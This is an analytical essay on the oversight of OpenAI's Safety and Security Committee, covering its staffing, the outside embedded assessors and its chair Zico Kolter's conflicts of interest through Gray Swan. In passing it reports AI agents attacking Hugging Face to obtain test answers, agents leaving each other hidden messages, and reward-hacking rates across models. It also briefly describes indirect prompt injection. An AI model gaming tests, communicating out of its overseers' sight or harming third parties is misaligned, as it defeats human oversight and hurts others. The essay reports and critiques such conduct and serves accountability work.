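The SSC's members are all part-time directors. As of September 2026, Not for Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Kolter confirmed in court that the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months before the trial. The hires it has announced work on grants and general operations. They include OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the grants for "AI resilience", and Jacob Trefethen, who leads those for life sciences. In September the Foundation still had no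 chief executive.

Money can't be the obstacle. The Foundation held a stake in the Group worth close to $200 billion, and in March it announced it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. A dozen experienced researchers would cost a small part of that, even at the salaries AI companies pay.

Taylor's testimony suggests another reason. On 12 May, the same day that Kolter gave evidence, Taylor was asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, and he indicated that it did not. He described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, and Not for Private Gain agrees that the nonprofit was never meant to do safety research itself. But Taylor chairs both boards, and his description of the nonprofit left out its job of checking the company's work on safety. If he thinks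 of the nonprofit mainly as a grantmaker, that would help explain why it has hired people to make grants.

The about 200 people Kolter counted as working on safety are all inside the company. They have the knowledge and the tools, but they report to the managers whose decisions the committee reviews. An employee who thinks a test was too easy may have to contradict a superior to say so. Their teams have also been unstable. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four that OpenAI has dissolved in roughly two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. OpenAI disputes that it dissolved Preparedness.

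OpenAI promised the states that the nonprofit would get some help. The Support and Services Agreement requires the Group to give the Foundation, at no charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. Neither the contract nor what the Group has provided under it is public. Not for Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this promise too, mostly because it could see no sign of staff for the committee or of a chief executive.

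Even if the Group lent the committee plenty of staff, those employees would expect to return to the company they had been checking. The committee would do better with a few people whom the Foundation hires and only the committee can dismiss. They could go through complete test results before a final review, track incidents from month to month, and ask which tests have no monitor. Part-time directors can do each of these things occasionally, but they are unlikely to do all of them every week. A separate staff would need access to some of OpenAI's most sensitive secrets, which would add a security risk, though a small one compared with the risk from the many employees who already have access.

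### What reaches the committee

As an observer, Kolter receives the Group's board papers, but the Foundation has not said whether Christiano does. Board papers are usually summaries, which managers finish after reaching their own conclusions. The warnings of 2026 began much lower in the organization, with a team that discovered agents were leaving each other messages and two employees who emailed executives. To hear about such warnings in time, the committee needs staff who are willing to talk to it.

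In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired wrote to the SSC and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni said that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal until the week before. All three had done work that the committee depends on. Korbak had studied why the newest models' reasoning had become harder to monitor, and was the technical contact for METR, one of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Balesni had worked on alignment tests and on the Hugging Face investigation.

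They have an interest in how people see their dismissal, and they acknowledged that other versions of events were circulating. But the effect they described does not depend on whose version is right, because fewer employees will take bad news to a director if they believe that openness about safety can get them fired.

### Outside assessors

Altman made his promise of employee-level access for outside evaluators in September 2026, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations:

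- Apollo Research is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that developers use to align and control them, and whether a model's reasoning would give this away.
- METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within the access that OpenAI has agreed to.
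- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.
- Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, on whether OpenAI's internal tests pick up deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

Only Transluce's agreement has a known link to the SSC. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce can take disputes with OpenAI over access or redactions to executives and then to the committee. Transluce can also go to the committee directly. OpenAI listed oversight and dispute resolution among its protocols for the assessments in general, so the other assessors may have a similar route.

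The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. The public will see less, because OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An internal model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack, so the most important findings may well reach the committee but nobody else outside the company.

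This gives the SSC technical evidence from people who don't work for OpenAI's managers, which the committee has mostly lacked. Transluce takes no payment for the work and controls its report's conclusions. OpenAI still has a good deal of influence, since it approves the individual assessors and decides whether they get any access beyond what they have negotiated.

Many researchers think the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Huo that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to retract quietly. Transluce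 itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for assessments of this kind and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and they can ask OpenAI to confirm anything they learn informally. Apollo may not publish what it hears from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may tell readers when OpenAI has refused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks people should welcome the pilot because the four groups are credible and the questions are good, but should be clear that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He is least convinced by the Goodfire agreement, which looks to him like contract work.

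The complaint about Slack matters for the committee because the trouble in 2026 was largely that some employees had seen warning signs and the right people had not acted on them. An assessor limited to a chosen set of tests, a list of approved contacts and no view of internal messages could have discovered that the tests were poor, but would probably have missed this failure, and the committee would have remained unaware of it.

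Transluce intends to publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined. If a dispute reaches the SSC, that report could give outsiders their first independent evidence of whether the committee sides with the people asking questions or with management. The six weeks run into January 2027, so the outcome isn't known yet.

### The annual report

OpenAI could explain how the committee works in the annual report it promised the two states. It had not published one by September 2026, almost a year after the recapitalization, and none appears to have come out by early December. Whether the report is late depends on when the first year is supposed to end, but for now there is no official account of the committee's work since the agreements.

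Not for Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose how it told the committee about each safety incident and what the committee did in response. It also calls for figures on the money, people and access to OpenAI's own technology that the committee receives, because a general description would not allow anyone to compare one year with the next. Its other requests are for examples of conflicts between directors' two loyalties, and for OpenAI to say whether it still stands by a promise in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-minded project that comes close to building AGI first.

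The company, not the Foundation, has the duty to publish. So unless the committee writes its own part, the public will learn about the committee from the company it oversees. Even so, if the company publishes specific dates and numbers, the attorneys general can check them against the documents they have the power to demand.

### If OpenAI goes public

The planned stock-market listing should not affect the Foundation's right to appoint the Group's directors, because that right comes from a special class of shares and does not depend on how many ordinary shares OpenAI sells. Not for Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm this, and to confirm the same about the committee's approval right.

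Sales of new shares would shrink the Foundation's ordinary stake, and it has probably shrunk already. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. If investors received only new shares for that money, the Foundation's 26% fell to about 22.3%. A smaller stake makes it slightly easier for the other shareholders to remove a director of the Group. If the Foundation votes its fraction *s* against removal, at one vote per share, the others need (2/3) ÷ (1 − *s*) of the remaining votes. That is about 90% when the Foundation holds 26% and 86% when it holds 22.3%, and it would be 78% if the stake ever dropped to 15%. Investors would still struggle to reach even the lowest of these figures.

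The Group also needs the Foundation's written approval for some changes a listing might involve, such as creating a new class of shares that can vote for directors or amending its charter in a way that disadvantages the Foundation's special shares. Nine of the eleven people who would decide whether to give that approval are also directors of the Group, which wants to list. Not for Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish any approval the Foundation gives.

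A listing would also affect the committee's everyday work. Its two formal requests for delay attracted no attention at the time, and the public learned of them only because Kolter had to testify. Once OpenAI's shares are publicly traded, news that the committee is holding back a major model could move the price within minutes. Directors would find it harder to disregard shareholders, as they are supposed to, and managers would have more reason to settle a disagreement before it became a formal request.

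On the other hand, a company that lists in the United States must tell investors who controls it, what its most important contracts are, and how its directors do business with it. These rules might require OpenAI to publish the contract that gives the committee its approval right. Ten state attorneys general have already asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into Altman's dealings before any listing, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

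## What can an academic add to a company's safety oversight?

The SSC has no known staff of its own and no published record, so much of its credibility comes from its chair. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, is one of OpenAI's sharper critics, and the company had served a subpoena on him at home while defending itself against Musk. He had little reason to be kind, but he told O'Brien in November 2025 that Kolter had "the sort of background that makes sense for this role". Calvin was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff, but said the commitments might turn out to be "words on paper".

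People may trust a professor in this post because they think that he understands the technology, that the company doesn't pay his salary, that he has a scholarly reputation to lose, or that academics are used to criticising one another openly. A person can have any of these qualities without the others, and each would affect a committee's decisions differently.

### Technical knowledge and a salary from elsewhere

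An expert can change a decision by asking a question nobody else on the committee would think of. Suppose staff report that a new model refused 98% of the dangerous requests they tried. A lawyer may reasonably find that reassuring, but someone who has built automated attacks will ask who wrote the requests and whether the testers adapted them after each refusal, because a real attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

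Kolter is well qualified to ask such questions, and he testified that the committee had asked for more data before some of its reviews. Those requests may reflect his expertise, but a careful lawyer might have made them too, and Kolter did not say what they were about.

Expertise also affects which risks a person notices. When Kolter listed his concerns to O'Brien, he mentioned an agent that reads "malicious text on the internet" and accidentally leaks data, the security of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and users who want help with bioweapons or cyberattacks. Most of these problems start with a hostile person, but nobody tricked the agents that attacked Hugging Face eight months later. A few examples from an interview, in which he also talked about mental health, are limited evidence, but they match his research. They suggest why the committee benefits from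 having Christiano, who has a different specialty.

Technical knowledge isn't unique to academics. Christiano isn't a professor, and OpenAI employs many people who know as much about its models as he or Kolter does. But a university is one of the few places to find people who have that knowledge and don't work for an AI company.

An outside salary matters because blocking a launch can put an employee's job at risk. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, Korbak and colleagues wrote that if people could now be fired for conduct that was normal a month earlier, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Tenure protects a professor from that uncertainty, because it is a permanent post that a university can end only for serious cause. If the Foundation's directors removed Kolter, he would still run his department in Pittsburgh.

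This should help most in a close case, where a person with more to lose would be tempted to find the evidence good enough. But Kolter testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. If he is right, no one has yet made him choose between his judgment and his seat, and the value of his outside salary remains a matter of theory. (A university salary also doesn't rule out financial interests elsewhere.)

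### Reputation and open criticism

Researchers depend on other people believing what they report. A professor who vouches for a model and is later found to have known about a serious flaw loses credibility that no company can restore. Academics therefore have a good reason to hold out for better evidence before they vouch for a model.

However, concern for reputation can only influence decisions that other people can see. The SSC doesn't announce its approvals or how its members voted. Kolter gets no credit for delaying a dangerous model, and he would get little blame for approving a poorly tested one unless something went badly wrong and the reason became public.

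So far OpenAI has probably gained more from Kolter's reputation than the public has. As O'Brien pointed out, he is the only person besides Bonta whom the California memorandum names, and critics such as Calvin gave the committee some benefit of the doubt because he chaired it. The public has had an interview and some brief testimony from him. By the time Christiano joined in September 2026, Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's incidents, and OpenAI had not answered the media's questions about his position, according to CNMO.

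Academics also publish the flaws they find in other people's work, and their colleagues mostly don't see this as disloyal. Kolter did this in 2023, when he published a method of attacking chatbots, including OpenAI's. An academic with this habit can keep busy directors from agreeing too quickly in private meetings, and can warn the public about a problem while there is still time to fix it.

Kolter has been polite about OpenAI in public, and there is no way to know how critical he is in private. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*, he looked forward to helping "guide the amazing work being done at OpenAI". Such language is common in announcements, but Christiano criticised the whole industry, including OpenAI, when he joined the committee. He also wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's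 other members and OpenAI's leaders took the problem.

His statement shows that a director may criticise in general terms. Directors must keep confidential what they learn on the board, but not their opinions about AI. Kolter could publish a similar assessment without revealing anything about a particular model, but there is no sign that he has done so.

### Research on professors as directors

Economists have studied professors on company boards for years, though not on safety committees. The best-known study, *Professors in the Boardroom and Their Impact on Corporate Governance* (Francis, Hasan and Wu, 2015), compares S&P 1500 companies that had directors from academia with those that did not. The S&P 1500 is an index of large, medium-sized and small American listed firms. The 2014 working paper of the same title covers 1998 to 2011, when around 40% of the firms had at least one such director.

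Companies with academic directors performed better financially. They also made better acquisitions and produced more patents, which other inventors cited more often. Several results concerned how closely the board watched its managers:

- The companies made smaller discretionary accruals, the accounting adjustments that managers can use to make profits look better.
- They paid their chief executives less.
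- Their boards were more likely to force out a chief executive after poor results.
- Their share prices reflected more information about the individual company.

The result on accruals is probably the closest to Kolter's job, since it concerns whether managers report honestly on the business to people who can't check everything themselves. But companies choose their directors, and a well-run company may be more likely both to invite a professor and to keep honest accounts. The association alone therefore doesn't show that the professors made the accounts more honest.

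Francis and colleagues also found that professors without administrative jobs accounted for the better performance. The obvious explanation is that administrators have less time to read a company's papers. Kolter runs a department, which puts him somewhere between a dean, who is mainly an administrator, and an ordinary professor. If Francis and colleagues counted department heads as administrators, he belongs to the group that did not account for the benefit. An average across hundreds of companies is weak evidence about one person, but it is better evidence that the committee needs staff to do the reading that a busy chair can't.

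Kolter's field also counts against him in this research. An earlier draft of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Academics on Corporate Boards Increase Profits* (2013), covered 1998 to 2006 and found the most positive effects from professors with business-related degrees. That makes sense if the aim is to raise profits, but it has little bearing on whether a director can judge a test for cyberattack capability.

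Other researchers have not always found a benefit. Duchin and colleagues found no significant relationship between having professors on American boards and companies' financial performance. *Business Professors in the Boardroom* (2021) found that business professors serving as independent directors in China protected small shareholders better against managers allied with a controlling shareholder, but that their companies invested less efficiently. It links the protection to the professors' ethical standards and concern for their reputations, and the inefficiency to their lack of industry experience.

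The Chinese result may be the most useful comparison for the SSC, which is also meant to protect outsiders from the people running a business, at some cost to that business. One important difference is that Kolter, unlike those professors, has worked in industry for most of his career.

A few studies measure outcomes other than money. *Impact of professor‐directors on Chinese firms' environmental performance* examines pollution and other environmental effects. It cites a 2017 study by Cho and colleagues, which found that companies with academic directors had higher ratings for social responsibility, in areas such as community donations, employee benefits and commitment to diversity. ESSEC Knowledge, a research site run by the French business school, attributes the higher ratings to professors' standards of professional ethics. These outcomes are closer to safety than profit is, but a company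 that gives generously to charity can still test its products badly.

Financial performance is a particularly poor measure of safety oversight because good oversight often looks like a loss. Suppose a month's delay costs OpenAI $500 million in sales and removes a one-in-a-hundred chance that a model will do $200 billion of damage. On average the delay prevents $2 billion of damage, four times what it costs. But OpenAI's accounts would show only the lost sales, whether or not the delay had prevented any damage. Even if the damage had happened, much of it might not have appeared in the accounts, because it would have fallen on other people, as it did at Hugging Face.

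### Google's council and Axon's ethics board

Technology companies have used academics as advisers more often than as directors. In 2019 Google set up a council of eight outsiders, five of them academics, to consider hard questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. According to Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), the council would meet four times that year, starting in April, to "inform" the company's work. Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions but did not commit to following any advice.

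Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Kolter's university, was listed as a member of Google's AI ethics council. On 30 March he tweeted that he had declined the invitation because he did not think the council was "the right forum". TechSpot's *Google shuts down AI ethics council over public image concerns* calls this a resignation, but the tweet it reproduces shows he never joined. More than 2,400 Google employees then signed a petition to remove another member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google dissolved the whole council on 4 April.

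Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, had meanwhile committed to staying on, according to KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*. Neither her choice nor Acquisti's seems to have mattered as much as the employees' petition. Google had already dropped a Pentagon contract because employees objected to its AI being used to analyse drone video.

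The AI Ethics Board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted longer and achieved more. Its 12 members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. Nine of them recalled in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had helped keep facial recognition out of Axon's products and get the company to withdraw a tool that collected social media data. They did this without formal power, so advice can work while a company is willing to listen.

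In May 2022, after more than a year of study, Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. The vote did not bind Axon. On 2 June, days after a gunman killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, chief executive Rick Smith announced that Axon would develop such drones for schools, a use the board had never considered. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the board, later said he had "begged" Smith to consult it first, as Axon had committed to do. Nine members resigned on 6 June, and Axon halted the project, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

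The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) found that Axon still hoped to develop the weapon despite the halt and had bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for the military and police. The old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website. An Axon executive led the new advisory council, which reviewed only "a limited number of products per year" and whose reports were not on the website. But Axon had not shipped any armed drones by then, so the resignations may have delayed them.

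The board's earlier success did not last either. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that could recognise about 7,000 people on a watch list, according to Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025). Friedman objected, but by then he was an outsider. The Daily Herald reported that Smith called the test "early-stage field research" and not a product launch.

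### What changes when the academic is a director

Kolter has powers that none of these advisers had, but he can tell the public less.

| | Power to stop a product | Access to information | What members can tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council, 2019 | None | Four planned meetings | General lessons, plus a summary from Google |
| Axon's ethics board, to 2022 | None | Consultation, which Axon skipped in June 2022 | Reports, votes and reasons |
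| OpenAI's outside assessors, 2026 | None | Access they negotiate with OpenAI | Findings, without confidential details |
| SSC | Can halt a release | Briefings for members, and the Group's board papers for the chair | Very little |

The SSC's veto matters most. If Axon's ethics board had held a similar power, its 8–4 vote would have ended the drone trial, and Smith could not have announced a larger project without breaking a binding commitment. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from the board, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop". The agreements with California and Delaware give the SSC some legal backing, because a state can go to court if OpenAI ignores the committee.

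A director also has a stronger right to information than an adviser. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had that right, but they complained that he had not been candid enough with them.

Fiduciary duty makes a director answerable for the decision itself, while an adviser can give an opinion and leave the rest to the company. An attorney general could sue Kolter if he approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The duty helps only because he owes it to OpenAI's mission. A professor on the main board of Axon, an ordinary company, would have owed a duty to the corporation and its shareholders, and could have found it harder to oppose a profitable drone than an unpaid critic outside the board would.

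In exchange, Kolter gives up much of his freedom to speak. The former Axon members published a report in January 2023 explaining their vote and the safeguards they had discussed, including a rule that no armed drone should ever fire autonomously. According to the Policing Project, the board took seriously the chance that the drones would save lives, but some members feared that police would abuse the drones or use force more often. Legislators and Axon's competitors could learn from the report. But when Kolter testified about the SSC's requests for delays and more data, he did not say which models they concerned or what had worried its members.

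### Resignation as a lever

An adviser with no vote can usually exert the most pressure by resigning and explaining why. A professor can threaten this more believably than most people because the university will still pay their salary. Kolter has better options than threatening to resign, such as voting against a release whenever a model comes before the committee. He can resign only once, and the other directors would then choose his replacement.

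Resignation would matter more in disputes outside the committee's formal powers, because Kolter would have little else to threaten. For example, the Foundation's board might try to narrow the SSC's authority, or the Group's board, on which Kolter has no vote, might cut the budget for safety testing.

Kolter's departure would matter less to OpenAI now than it once did. Until Christiano joined, no other director was eligible for the chair, so if Kolter had left, OpenAI would have had to find a new director quickly and explain itself to two attorneys general. Now Christiano could take over. But if the two left together, OpenAI would have no eligible chair and no director who served only on the Foundation's board, so a joint threat to leave would be much stronger than Kolter's used to be.

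A company can survive losing one director far more easily than losing its staff, and the number of people involved mattered in the earlier cases too. Nine of Axon's 12 advisers left at once, and Altman got his job back in 2023 after nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave.

A single resignation can still attract attention. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic to warn the public about what he considered irresponsible AI development. Four days later, Huo (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* that the heads of both companies were urging caution and that OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing. Coxon's departure was at most one of several pressures. The Hugging Face attack had already alarmed people, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

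Leaving clearly gave people more freedom to talk. On 5 October, Coxon and other former insiders testified before the New York City Council. A former OpenAI researcher warned there that safety fixes might be "duct tape that will fall off later". Representatives of four AI companies could not tell the council how large the risk was (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI laboratories should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

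Kolter would have less freedom than this suggests, because a director normally has to keep the board's confidences even after leaving. He could say he was resigning over safety, but probably not which model worried him or what the tests had found. OpenAI could then say it disagreed, and outsiders couldn't judge who was right. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had a similar problem. They gave the public almost no reasons, other people offered their own explanations, and the board lost the argument within days.

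Confidentiality weakens the threat of resignation less with the attorneys general than with the press. They could learn where to look from even a vague resignation, and they can demand documents that a newspaper can't. OpenAI's managers know this, so a private threat might work well without anyone outside hearing of it, though there is no evidence that Kolter has made one.

Kolter could also stay and put his objections in writing. The memorandum doesn't prevent a member from asking for a dissent to be recorded in the minutes. He would keep his vote and his access to information, and the attorneys general would have a dated, specific record to read if the model later did harm. Managers would have to consider that before overriding him.

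## What conflicts come with being a professor, a company founder and OpenAI's overseer at once?

Kolter can risk annoying OpenAI's managers because he has other work, but one of his other jobs also ties him to OpenAI. Gray Swan AI, the security company he co-founded, tests OpenAI's models, and OpenAI uses its platform.

A person has a conflict of interest when they owe a duty to one party and have another interest that could reasonably sway them, whether or not it does. By that definition Kolter has several conflicts, though nothing public suggests he has acted on any of them. They still matter because outsiders can't watch the SSC make decisions and have to judge it largely by who its members are and what other interests they have.

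### Kolter's jobs

| Role | Since | Latest public confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the Machine Learning Department, Carnegie Mellon | June 2024 | January 2026, on his website |
| OpenAI director and chair of the SSC | August and September 2024 | September 2026, by the OpenAI Foundation |
| Co-founder of Gray Swan | By August 2024, as chief technical adviser | December 2026, as chief scientist |
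| Chief expert at Bosch | By August 2024 | January 2026, on his website |

All of this was public. OpenAI mentioned his posts at Bosch and Gray Swan when it appointed him. At *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, a public question session with an audience interested in AI safety, the host introduced him as a founder of Gray Swan, an OpenAI board member and a department head.

Kolter's job at Bosch raises the fewest concerns about conflicts of interest, because Bosch doesn't compete with OpenAI to build the most advanced models, though it could well be a customer.

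Zico Kolter's role at Gray Swan seems to have grown. In January 2026 his website still described him as the company's chief technical adviser, which sounds like occasional help. By May he was its chief scientist, and Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* lists him as one of four people on the leadership team. The company may only have changed his title, but if his work also grew, it did so while he was overseeing OpenAI, one of the companies Gray Swan evaluates.

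### Pay and shares

Any fee from OpenAI is probably a minor issue. A US charity has to list each director's pay, including pay from related companies, in its annual tax return, Form 990, so the Foundation can't keep a fee private for long. Shares would matter more, because a shareholder, unlike someone on a flat fee, gains from an early launch. Before the recapitalization, OpenAI said publicly that its independent directors held no equity in it. It is less clear whether that rule still applied after the change to ordinary stock.

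A stake in Gray Swan could be worth far more than a director's fee. In May 2026 the company raised $40 million in a round led by the venture capital firms Wing and Madrona. If the investors took a fifth of the company, which would be fairly typical, they valued it at $200 million, and a founder with a tenth would hold $20 million on paper. Both fractions are guesses, because Gray Swan is private and doesn't have to publish who owns it. Kolter may hold more than a tenth, less, or nothing.

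Dan Hendrycks, one of Kolter's co-founders at Gray Swan, did give up his stake. In 2024 California was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI developers test their models for catastrophic risks. Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, supported the bill, and critics suspected that Gray Swan would profit from selling the tests. The company responded that he would divest his entire holding "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and that it was not, and would not become, an "AI compliance auditing company".

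Hendrycks had no power over the bill, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed. Kolter can vote on whether OpenAI may release a model, so the case for him to give up his shares, if he still has any, looks stronger.

### OpenAI as a user of Gray Swan

Gray Swan's commercial connection to OpenAI goes back at least to Kolter's first months on the board. In October 2024, two months after he joined, an item in Gray Swan's *Latest News* described the startup as "bulletproofing AI models for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic". The May 2026 funding announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), was more specific, naming Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. By then Gray Swan had more than 20 customers, and developers had cited its work in 11 recent system cards, including OpenAI's.

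Link doesn't state how much OpenAI pays, or explicitly say that it pays at all. But one of the investors, Jake Flomenberg of Wing, boasted in the same announcement that few security vendors "count frontier labs as customers". He also said that other businesses now hold their AI systems to the standard Gray Swan sets for the labs. Having OpenAI as a customer is therefore worth more to Gray Swan than whatever OpenAI pays, because it helps sell the product to other businesses, such as a bank choosing a security supplier.

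*Not for Private Gain* lists directors' ties to several OpenAI customers but not to Gray Swan, which is a supplier. A tie to a supplier is in one respect worse, because OpenAI's managers can drop a supplier that annoys them but will nearly always keep selling to a customer that does.

This financial interest could push him either way. A chair who wanted to keep OpenAI's managers happy might go easy on a launch, while one who wanted more business for his company might send models back for more outside testing, which would look like caution to outsiders. Counting the SSC's delays therefore can't show whether the interest affected its decisions.

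A more practical problem arises when the committee considers evidence from Gray Swan itself. The company sells its evaluations to AI developers as findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", according to Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. OpenAI cites some of them, so the SSC has probably received Gray Swan results. Kolter is the member best able to say whether a test was too easy, but he would then be judging his own company's work. Strict rules bar accountants from auditing books they helped to prepare, because people are slow to see faults in their own work, even when no money is involved.

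On the same page, Gray Swan offers developers in regulated fields documentation "that satisfies regulators and auditors". This doesn't strictly break the 2024 promise, because producing evidence for an auditor is different from being one, but it brings the company close to the business it had promised to stay out of.

As Gray Swan's chief scientist, Kolter could also learn the secrets of OpenAI's competitors. Several laboratories include the company's benchmarks in their checks before releasing a model. When Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, it let automated attackers refine their approach over as many as 200 attempts. Kolter could in principle know where a competitor's unreleased model is weak, and he learns the same about OpenAI's models through his role there. Anthropic and Meta presumably know about his OpenAI seat and have kept working with Gray Swan.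 They may trust its safeguards or have found few alternatives as good.

### The December 2026 tracker

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan began releasing its results to the public in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. An OpenAI model came first in the test that drew the most attention, which measures reward hacking, such as tampering with the program that scores a task.

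| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A favourable score alone is not evidence of bias. Some developer has to come first, and OpenAI had strong reasons to train this behaviour out of its models after its agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. The differences at the top are also less certain than they look. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and ran each variant five times. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and its true rate could plausibly lie between 1.2% and 7.8%. The range for Fable 5.2 is probably similar, so some of the gap between it and Astra may be luck,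 but the gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large for luck to explain.

The other benchmarks don't suggest that Gray Swan designed its tests to flatter OpenAI. Google's models were the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. These attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in only 2.3% of cases, and Anthropic's models were close behind. OpenAI does well on some of the others. Astra's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons failed on 1.4% of single attempts, compared with 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break in a public contest in November. Attackers in these contests aren't told which model they face, so they can't favour one.

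Bias could still enter earlier, when researchers make routine decisions about what counts as cheating, which scenarios to include and how to grade doubtful runs. After the Mythos Preview tests, Gray Swan and Anthropic found mistakes in how one benchmark had been graded, and Anthropic published the corrected figures. That was the right thing to do, but it shows that a developer can influence its own score. A company that knows the evaluator well may also get better at anticipating the tests.

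Gray Swan has taken some precautions. It pays for the public tests itself, has a written conflict-of-interest policy and publishes the data for each model and environment. It sensibly keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, but this means outsiders can't repeat the test. The best check would be for another group to write its own cheating scenarios and see whether the models rank in roughly the same order.

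Public disclosure of Kolter's roles is weaker. The May announcement calls him chief scientist and co-founder and quotes him on helping companies "deploy AI with confidence", but doesn't mention OpenAI's board. He also presented the tracker to the press. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, gives his Gray Swan titles and his hope that developers will compete on safety as well as capability. Faisal's account calls him a co-founder of Gray Swan. Both articles report that OpenAI's model came first, but neither mentions that Kolter chairs OpenAI's safety committee.

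Both articles cite the attack on Hugging Face to explain why reward hacking matters. Kolter said nothing publicly about that summer's incidents until at least September. When he did talk to the press about this kind of failure, he was presenting a product of his own company, Gray Swan, which can expect more business when AI agents misbehave. There's no reason to think he welcomed the attack, but one sentence about his OpenAI seat would have let readers judge for themselves and would not have hurt Gray Swan.

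### Carnegie Mellon

A university has reason to worry that a professor with outside jobs may neglect his students, steer research toward whatever helps his company, or use university laboratories for private work. Carnegie Mellon must also meet the conditions attached to its federal research money. The National Science Foundation requires universities to have and enforce a written conflict-of-interest policy. Researchers must disclose financial interests that their work could affect, and the university must manage, reduce or remove any conflict before it spends the grant.

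That requires Carnegie Mellon to review Kolter's interests, but it doesn't entitle the public to see what the university decided. When the university announced his OpenAI appointment, it listed his jobs at Bosch and Gray Swan without explaining how it would handle them. It also didn't say whether it had a partnership with OpenAI or had received money or computing credits from it. OpenAI gives academic researchers credits to use its models, and someone in a large machine learning department has very likely applied for them. A few credits would hardly influence anyone, but a large gift might, because Kolter would be running the department that received it while overseeing the company that gave it.

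Carnegie Mellon may not be a neutral judge of Gray Swan, either. The startup came out of the university's research, and universities often take a small stake in companies that license their inventions. A famous spin-off and a professor on OpenAI's board also help the university attract students and donors.

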